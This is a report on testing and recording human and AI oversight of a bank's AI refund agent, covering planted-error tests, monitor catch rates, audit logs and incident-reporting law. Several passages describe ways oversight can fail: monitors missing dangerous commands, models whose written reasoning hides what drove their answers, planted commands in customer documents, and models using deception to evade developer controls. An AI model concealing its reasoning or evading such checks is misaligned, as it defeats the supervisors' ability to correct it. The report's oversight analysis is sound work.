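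She also needs information from sources other than the agent. If her screen shows only a summary saying "duplicate charge confirmed" above a green button, she can do little except agree. The screen should show the customer's message, the two charges, the rule that applies and the trigger that sent her the case. The draft recommends that a firm buying AI from another company check how far the design allows effective oversight. A bank can do this before signing the contract by having its own reviewers try the approval screen on 20 old cases.

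Authority means the reviewer can refuse a payment, change the amount or ask for more evidence without her manager's permission. She should also be able to pause the agent's payments if she sees the same error several times in an hour. A reviewer who can only add a comment for someone else to consider cannot stop a payment. The draft also recommends that staff who did not design or develop the system monitor it after launch, so that nobody has to report faults in their own work.

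Finally, the bank must not penalise her for intervening. If it measures reviewers by cases closed per hour, she scores worse for a refusal that takes ten minutes to write up than for an approval that takes ten seconds. The draft suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. The bank should not record an error against a reviewer who held up a 900-euro refund for good reason, even if the claim turned out to be genuine. A supervisor can ask to see the reviewers' targets and bonus rules, which may contradict the bank's oversight policy.

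## Testing whether human oversight works

A refund reviewer can have enough time, a clear interface and the authority to refuse a payment, and still approve one she should have stopped. If a bank promises a trained reviewer for every refund above 200 euros, a supervisor can ask it to measure how many wrong refunds the reviewers catch, because the promise alone doesn't show this.

### Why naming a reviewer is not enough

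Research on earlier automated systems gives good reason to test whether human oversight works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies on algorithms such as those that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Some policies restricted fully automated decisions, some relied on officials' freedom to override the algorithm, and others demanded "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people could not reliably do what any of these policies expected.

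People overseeing algorithms have both trusted them too much and overridden them badly. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often departed from risk scores, usually for the worse. They frequently detained defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

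Green also argued that ineffective oversight can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame from the managers who chose it to the staff who operate it. Green proposed instead that a public agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before using an algorithm. A financial supervisor has no obvious way to seek public approval for a bank's software, but it can require the bank to produce such evidence.

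More recent research shows that automation bias depends on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. This is a reason to make refusing a refund as quick as approving one.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and three other studies with such experts found only weak evidence of bias. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Experiments on volunteers may therefore exaggerate how often trained refund reviewers defer to the agent, so the bank needs to test its own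 staff.

### Experiments on reviewing agents' work

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if they approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

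The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study when it replaced most permission prompts with an automated check. But even if careful staff caught such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

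People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When the software asked about every action, participants approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond what the agent should have done, refusing about 60%. Among the first 94 people analysed, those who instead wrote their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who were asked each time (95% interval 10 to 40 points). Only 16 people wrote rules, but the result is a reason for banks to be cautious about replacing approvals with even a well-written policy.

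In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how reviewers miss errors. They had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Although participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

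In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. These extra checks could miss the billing defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

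Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where it remained, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A bank should therefore choose reviewers who know refunds well, even if they have never used an agent.

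A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### What reviewers need in order to notice

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study from the research institute Data & Society, help explain why an attentive person can miss an agent's mistake. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They also interviewed people who build, use and study agents. In their account, effective oversight has four components:

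- knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail;
- observation of its steps as well as its final output;
- control over its tools, data and permitted actions;
- intervention in time to correct or stop it.

Intervention depends on the other three, but firms that build agents mostly provide ways to intervene. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

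In Passi and Singh's clearest example, which concerns auditing after the event, the laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the researchers found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Similarly, a refund agent could pay the right amount by copying the customer's figure without checking the charge. A reviewer who looked only at the amount would approve the refund and miss that the agent would also pay a false claim.

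Reading every step an agent takes is impractical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one geography question.

Passi and Singh think it is even harder to monitor an agent while it works, and they recommend showing the overseer a few cues that reveal important failures. One researcher, for example, plotted the positions of a walking fly's left and right legs. The legs should move in opposite phase, so any other pattern meant something had already gone wrong. But the plot could still look normal when an indexing error had attached every label to the wrong video frame. The team examined its agents' work mainly after each run, so the study offers less direct evidence on live monitoring than on auditing.

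Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The laboratory's staff disagreed about how much to specify. Brief instructions left the agent to guess at the method, but staff who wrote detailed ones could end up doing so much of the thinking that the agent's success proved little. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions but cost less to run.

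The study covers one laboratory and does not measure how often overseers catch errors. Its four components are most useful for diagnosing a poor result. If refund reviewers keep letting the same error through, the bank can check whether they didn't know about it, couldn't see it, had no way to prevent it or acted too late.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Banks already record how often reviewers approve refunds, but a high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are inattentive. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Many users probably approve prompts by reflex. However, most prompts concern safe commands, which a careful person would also approve, and users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

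When errors are rare, the approval rate is nearly the same whether oversight is excellent or absent. Suppose 1% of the bank's large refunds are wrong, or four of the 400 that reviewers see each day. If reviewers approve every valid claim, those who catch every error approve 396 refunds (99%), those who catch 70% of the errors approve about 397, and those who never read anything approve all 400.

A low approval rate doesn't show that oversight works either. If 1% of claims are wrong, a reviewer who refuses 40 claims a day at random stops an average of 0.4 wrong refunds and delays about 40 honest customers. Green criticises official guidance that expects people to disagree with an algorithm regularly, because people tend to override algorithms badly. If a system needs frequent overrides to be acceptable, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

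Trends are more informative, though still ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become careless, or the agents' code may have improved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

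Some users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The figures don't measure how many harmful actions went uninterrupted.

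Turning approvals off can be harmful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files.

Besides very short reviews, a supervisor can check the bank's records for other signs of rubber-stamping, such as reviewers approving cases without opening the transactions or spending as long on simple cases as on complicated ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time probably went on the repair itself. Counting clicks and keystrokes would mislead the bank, since participants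 who fixed a defect spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading.

### How to run a planted-error test

The bank can measure how many errors its reviewers catch only if it knows where the errors are. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking compliance with the AI Act's oversight requirements. An auditor can use a checklist, with questions such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button, or researchers can run experiments to see whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. A checklist is inexpensive, but an auditor using one can approve oversight that doesn't work. Experiments take time and expertise, their results may not apply in other settings, and it is unclear how often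 firms should repeat them.

Refund reviews are easier to test than many other kinds of oversight, because most refund claims have a right answer that the bank can establish in advance. The bank's risk team, which does not manage the reviewers, can invent claims with known errors and place them in the normal queue. One might ask for a refund that the bank has already paid, and another might present two nights at a hotel as a duplicate charge. The team should also add some unusual but valid claims, so that a reviewer cannot score well by refusing everything odd.

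Each invented claim needs a marker that the payment software can read but the reviewer cannot see. If she approves the claim, the software records her decision and pays nothing. The bank should try this on a test copy first, use invented customers and accounts, and keep the claims out of its real refund statistics.

Reviewers should know that the bank plants errors, but not when it does so or which cases they are in. If the bank added 100 cases with planted errors to a single day's 400 cases, they would make up one case in five and the reviewers would soon notice. Spreading them over 20 days, at five a day, would add only 15 minutes of work a day and raise the share of wrong cases from 1% to about 2%.

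The result can depend on which errors are planted. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of defects, depending on the task. A bank that wanted a good score could plant obvious errors. The supervisor should therefore approve the mix, base it partly on past complaints and losses, and ask for results by type of error.

| Measure | How the bank obtains it | What should prompt questions |
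|---|---|---|
| Share caught | Planted errors that reviewers refuse or query | A low share overall or for one type of error |
| Valid claims refused | Planted valid claims that reviewers refuse | A good catch rate that comes from refusing too much |
| Time per review | Time from opening a case to deciding it | Decisions faster than the evidence can be read |
| Override rate | Real cases in which reviewers change the agent's decision | A sudden fall, or none for weeks |
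| Time to stop | Time from the first of a run of identical errors until payments pause | Reviewers who notice but don't know how to pause the agent |

Measuring how long it takes a person to stop the agent requires a separate drill on a test copy. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists confirming that a person can take control at any time among its verification methods, and the drill can confirm this too. The refund agent decides 400 small cases an hour, so it would decide another 200 during a 30-minute delay.

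### Interpreting the results

Suppose the reviewers catch 70 of the 100 planted errors. The result is partly luck, because they might have caught 65 or 75 of another 100 errors of the same kinds. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 60% to 78%. If the test were smaller and they caught 14 of 20 errors, also 70%, the interval would be much wider, from about 48% to 85%.

If 1% of all refund decisions are wrong, the reviewers see four wrong decisions a day and approve about 1.2 of them, or between 0.9 and 1.6 given the interval. Another 96 wrong decisions are among the 9,600 small cases that nobody reviews. Human review therefore stops about 2.8 of the day's 100 wrong decisions.

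Each large refund matters more, so reviewing them may still be worthwhile. But perfect reviewers would stop only 1.2 more wrong decisions a day, while halving the agent's error rate would prevent 48 among the small cases alone. A supervisor that looked only at the 70% could press the bank to spend money on the wrong improvement.

The bank should also compare reviewers' performance in the first and second halves of the shift, planting the same mix of errors in each. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 in the first half and 30 of 50 in the second, their catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. The true difference could be about 2 to 36 points, so the bank should repeat the test before redesigning its shifts. In the meantime, it can easily try longer breaks or a change of task after two hours.

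With six reviewers, each would see only about 17 of the 100 planted errors, too few to rank the reviewers fairly. Punishing reviewers for their results would also encourage them to refuse anything doubtful. Feedback is a better use of the results. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

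If reviewers keep missing one type of error, the bank can test a different approval screen. It could copy the experimental design in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which divided 80 volunteers among four screens and had each person decide on 12 actions. Two of the screens showed the same facts, but one listed them by time and the other organised them around the actions' combined consequences. Comparing two such screens can separate the effect of better presentation from the effect of more information.

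Sending reviewers more cases may reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request and finds that safety is greatest when the agent refers only some of its actions. This result comes from a model, not from tests on people, but it is consistent with the decline that Anthropic measured over long sessions. Before lowering its approval threshold from 200 to 100 euros, the bank should test whether its reviewers catch as many errors when they have more cases to review.

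There is no established pass mark. A supervisor could set one for each type of error based on the harm it causes, requiring reviewers to catch a higher share of payments to strangers' accounts than of refunds that are ten euros too high. The test is also less useful where people disagree about the right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so a planted "unfair" loan decision tests whether reviewers apply the definition the bank has chosen.

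### AI monitors as an aid to reviewers

An AI monitor, a second AI system that checks the agent's actions, does not get tired and can read all 10,000 cases. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and did no worse in longer sessions. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, agrees that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting prompt injection.

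People added very little to the automated check. The testers had refused six of the 116 commands that it allowed, or about 5%, well below their overall refusal rate of 13.6%. A bank therefore cannot assume that two layers of review fail independently. If it tests the monitor and the reviewers separately and multiplies their miss rates, it will probably overestimate how much they catch together, so the planted errors have to pass through both layers in the same test.

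A monitor is most useful for decisions that no person reviews. Suppose one checks the 9,600 small refund decisions made each day before they take effect, catches 89% of the 96 wrong ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would hold about 275 decisions a day, of which about 85 would be wrong. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take nearly 14 hours a day, which would require three more reviewers. If the reviewers recognised 70% of the flagged errors, about 36 wrong decisions a day would get through instead of 96. The 89% comes from a coding experiment, and nobody knows whether a refund monitor would match it, so the bank would have to measure its own monitor's detection rate.

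The false alarm rate matters as much as the catch rate. If the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of valid decisions, it would hold more than 1,000 cases a day, and reviewers might start dismissing its warnings as they do other prompts.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists triggering human review as one use of AI monitoring, but says the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at UK AISI, found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A monitor that passed its test in January may therefore do worse after the software firm switches to a newer model in June. The bank should repeat the planted-error test before each switch and keep human approval for the largest payments. Anthropic still recommends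 that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

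## Keeping records and reporting incidents

When someone disputes a real refund, the bank has to work out from its records what happened, whereas in a planted-error test it knows in advance which refunds are wrong. A supervisor who looks into the case months later has to rely on the same records. An ordinary payment record, which holds the date, amount and account, proves that the money left the bank but doesn't show whether the model, a setting or the reviewer was at fault.

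### What a record must contain

An outsider should be able to establish from the records who authorised the task, which versions ran, what the agent saw, what it did, who approved it and what followed. Suppose a customer claims on 3 November that a hotel charged her 340 euros twice. The bank's agent proposes a refund and a reviewer approves it. Two weeks later, the hotel objects that the customer had booked two rooms. The middle column of the table below lists the fields the bank needs, and the last column fills them in for this example.

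| Question | Fields | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the task? | Case number, agent's identifier, responsible person, permissions in force | Case 7F3A; refund agent, copy 3; head of refunds; may refund existing charges, with consent above €200 |
| Which versions ran? | Exact versions of the model, agent, instructions, tools and settings | Model of 12 September; agent 4.1; instructions 27; tool list 9; settings 14 |
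| What did the agent see? | Every input, with its source and time | Customer's message; two €340 charges dated 30 October; refund rules; no earlier disputes with the hotel; fraud-checking agent's verdict of "no concern" |
| What did it do? | Each tool call, with its inputs, permission check and result | 10:14:07 to 10:14:31: three lookups, one call to the fraud-checking agent, one request to refund €340; payment software holds the request |
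| Who approved it? | Reviewer, contents of the screen, decision, times | Reviewer 17; screen with the message, both charges and the rule; opened 10:41:10, approved 10:43:52 |
| What followed? | Effects, complaints, corrections | €340 paid at 10:43:53; hotel sends two room numbers on 17 November; bank accepts its evidence on 20 November |

Neither the agent nor the reviewer had the room numbers, because none of the agent's tools retrieves hotel invoices. The bank should therefore add such a tool or have the agent ask customers how many rooms they booked. If the record had contained only "duplicate charge, €340, approved by reviewer 17", the bank would probably have blamed the reviewer.

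The version fields have to be exact, because a name such as "latest model" can refer to one model in October and another in November. The bank should also record requests that its software refused, since a series of refused payments may be the first sign of an attack.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post that promotes an open-source logging tool on a European Commission forum, argues for recording a decision and a reason for every consequential action. Its example is an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each call can look harmless on its own, but in that order they match a common pattern of data theft. Remy Wehrung, a commenter, objected that the more basic question is why anyone granted the three permissions together. The reply was that, without a record of the agent's actions, a deployer's justification rests only on its own word. A supervisor can require both a record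 of the agent's actions and a record of who granted each permission and why.

### Logging and retention under the AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they probably don't cover the refund agent. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale and monitor its operation in use.

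The Act lists minimum log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. They are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant. A provider could try to argue that a log of final credit scores is enough, although nobody could use it to reconstruct how the agent reached a score.

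Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, so a supervisor may still be able to read how a firm designed an agent long after the logs of the agent's actions are gone.

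Six months is too short a time to keep records for refund claims, because EU payment law gives customers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised or incorrectly executed payment. A customer could complain in month ten, after the bank had deleted its records of the agent's steps in month six. A financial supervisor should set the retention period to match the time limit for complaints, plus the time it takes to resolve them.

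### Unfinished standards

Technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers event logging in AI systems. National standards bodies voted on its draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, human oversight and transparency.

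Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act's requirements. In June 2026, the international text was a final draft and the European one was at public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, now refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still lists the European version of that text as a final draft.

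A firm that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, but only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. Until then, a firm can use the drafts as a guide but not as proof of compliance. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the technical standards under development would probably not fully address agents' risks.

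### How much space the logs need

Storage costs are not a good reason to keep less. A refund that takes the agent five steps produces 12 log entries: the customer's request, five requests from the model, five results from tools and the outcome. At 5 kilobytes an entry, 10,000 such decisions a day produce 600 megabytes of logs. That comes to about 110 gigabytes over six months, which fits on an ordinary laptop, and about 240 gigabytes over 13 months.

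Logs can take up much more space if the software saves the model's full input at every step, because it then stores the customer's message again and again. If each of the twelve entries also contains all the earlier ones, a case takes up 390 kilobytes instead of 60, and six months of logs would need about 714 gigabytes. The software can avoid this by saving each item once and referring to it afterwards.

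### Following a case from one firm to another

Another firm runs the fraud-checking agent, so the bank's log contains only the agent's verdict. If the supervisor asks how the agent reached "no concern" in case 7F3A, the other firm has to find the right run among thousands.

A shared identifier solves this. The bank's software creates a random number for the case and sends it with every request to another firm. Each firm saves that number in its records, along with identifiers for the current step and the step that triggered it. The supervisor can then collect the records from all four firms and reconstruct the case as a tree, with the fraud check as a branch of the refund. The W3C, which develops web standards, has published a common format for such identifiers, called Trace Context. The number should be random rather than the customer's account number, which would reveal her identity to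 every supplier.

The firms' clocks also have to agree. Suppose the refund agent asks for a fraud check at 10:14:20 and receives the verdict one second later. If the other firm's clock is three seconds slow, its record will put the verdict at 10:14:18, before the bank asked for it. The step identifiers still give the right order in this case, but they can't show whether a reviewer withdrew her consent before or after another firm's software sent the payment. Firms can synchronise their clocks automatically over the internet, and each should record how far its clock has drifted.

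Finally, the contracts have to settle who keeps which part and for how long. One workable division for the refund agent is:

| Firm | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Exact model version and a reference number for each request |
| Software firm | Every version of the agent and its instructions |
| Integrator | Tool calls, permission checks and changes to settings |
| Bank | The agent's inputs and outputs, approvals, payments and complaints |

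The bank should keep the inputs and outputs itself, because a model developer may delete its customers' data after a few weeks. All four firms need to keep their records for the same minimum period. If the integrator deletes its records of permission checks after six months and the bank keeps everything else for 13 months, nobody can explain why the software allowed a payment made eight months ago.

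A supervisor can test the arrangement by picking five old cases, including one involving another firm's agent, and asking the bank to assemble the full record of each within two working days.

### Detecting altered records

A firm that faces a claim for damages has a motive to edit its log. A chain of hashes makes such edits detectable. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text that gives the same code.

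Each record's hash depends on the record itself and on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here, H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash of record i, and the first record uses an agreed starting value, h(0). Suppose someone later changes the reviewer named in record 2. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Original content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
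|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer claims €340 | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | Reviewer 17 approves €340 | 7e09 | c3b2 |
| 3 | Software pays €340 | 15df | 88a0 |
| 4 | Hotel objects | d602 | 4b7e |

An auditor who recalculates the hash of record 2 gets c3b2, but the log still contains 7e09, so the auditor knows someone changed the record. If that person also replaces 7e09 with c3b2, the check fails at record 3, whose stored hash depends on the old value. To hide the change, they would have to replace the hash of every later record too.

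Anyone with full control of the log can rewrite the chain quickly, because a computer can recalculate a day's 120,000 hashes in about a second. The bank therefore has to send the latest hash every hour to someone outside its control, such as the software firm or an independent archive. If the outsider holds d602, a rewritten chain that ends in 4b7e will not match, which reveals the tampering. The bank could still alter a record after writing it but before sending out the next hash, so a shorter interval is safer.

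The chain can't reveal events that nobody recorded, or records that were false when the software wrote them. If the integrator adds a payment tool and forgets to connect it to the log, for example, the other records still form a valid chain.

To find missing events, the bank has to compare the log with a record that the agent's software doesn't produce. If the bank's ledger contains 4,213 refunds for a day and the log contains 4,209, four refunds are missing from the log. The comparison is harder for actions that move no money. To check whether the agent read customer records without logging it, the bank needs the customer database's own list of who opened each record.

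### What a model's written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In the hotel case, the log might contain "two identical charges on one date, so this is a duplicate". This text may omit what actually determined the output, even though investigators will want to treat it as the reason for the refund.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers by giving them multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but there is little reason to assume the problem has gone away. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has asked OpenAI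 and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can point investigators to something they would otherwise miss. For example, if it mentions a "pre-approved refund" that appears nowhere in the bank's rules, they should look for a planted command in the customer's documents. Some developers release only a summary of the reasoning, which the record should label as such.

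An experiment gives better evidence of what caused a decision. The bank can rerun the hotel case 20 times on a test copy with the duplicate charge removed. If the agent still proposes a refund in 18 of the runs, the duplicate charge probably did not cause the decision, even if the agent's written reasoning says it did. One rerun is not enough because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. The experiment also requires the original model version, so the bank should ask the developer how long old versions will remain available.

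### Personal data and trade secrets in logs

Full logs contain customers' messages and transactions, including payments to clinics, churches or political parties. They also record how long each reviewer spent on each case, which a manager could misuse to monitor staff. Under data protection law, the bank must have a reason for each kind of data it keeps, limit who can read it and delete it when that reason no longer applies. The log should never contain passwords or secret keys.

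Deleting an old message makes the hash chain fail its check. One solution is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and calculate the hashes from the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the bank destroys the key, so nobody can read the data but the chain still passes the check.

Suppliers also have secrets. The software firm may not want the bank, which could become a competitor, to read the agent's full instructions. The firm can keep the text private and give the bank only a hash of each version. If there is a dispute, the firm shows the instructions to the supervisor, who recalculates the hash and confirms that this was the version in use.

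### What counts as a serious incident under the AI Act

A log helps the supervisor only if somebody reports that there is something to look for. Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
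- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "indirectly" broadly. It includes cases where a bank refuses a loan after a credit-scoring system wrongly marks the applicant as unreliable. But the draft narrows the third category to infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale, such as when a system excludes people from certain neighbourhoods.

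A single wrongly refused loan is unlikely to be reportable, but the same fault across a whole district would be. Each applicant sees only her own refusal, so the bank or the provider has to find the pattern by comparing many records. If neither does, the authority will not hear about the most important kind of incident a credit-scoring agent can cause.

The draft also excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors or by use that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen. This gives providers a reason to blame users, and detailed records are the best way to check whether the blame is justified.

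### Who reports, and by when

| Rules | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to the market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | In force |
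| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
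| DORA | Bank to its financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | In force |

All the deadlines in Article 73 of the AI Act are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did, and it can send an incomplete report first. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a bank using the system waited ten days before telling the software firm that provides it, the firm might have only five days left to report.

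The European Commission's draft reduces this risk by giving the deployer 24 hours to inform the provider. The deployer must also inform the authority. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. A bank therefore needs access to the information needed for an Article 73 report, even if it never expects to write one.

A provider must investigate without delay, but until it has told the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft counts software updates, changed settings and edited log files as possible alterations. If the software firm wants to repair the credit-scoring agent quickly, it should first save an exact copy of the agent and its logs and notify the authority.

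The start date for incident reporting is unclear because the July 2026 amendments to *Article 113* postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set out their main duties, but Article 73 is in another chapter. In practice, no incidents can be reported under Article 73 until the definition applies. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, accordingly gives the later dates for incident reporting too. The page still lists the Commission's guidance as a draft.

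Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under the Code of Practice, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in future.

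### The American laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate only developers of frontier models, which both laws define by the computing power used in training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that it depends on a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened.

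The difference matters when evidence comes in slowly. Suppose a developer has good reason on Monday morning to believe an incident has occurred but confirms it only on Friday. New York's deadline would be Thursday morning, before the developer had confirmed the incident.

New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

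- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

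Only the fourth can apply before anyone has been harmed. An agent wrongly paying out 160,000 euros would fall far short of meeting any of them. The report can be short, but it must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Members of the public can also report incidents. Only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be penalized for failing to report. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

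### A refund failure under DORA

The most relevant rules for the refund agent are in DORA, which requires a bank to report major incidents involving its technology. The bank must submit an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notification and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

An incident is usually major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of several thresholds, which include a cost of more than 100,000 euros and an effect on more than 10% of the service's average daily transactions. The bank normally pays about 4,000 small refunds a day, so a faulty update that led to 800 wrong refunds worth 160,000 euros would probably cross both.

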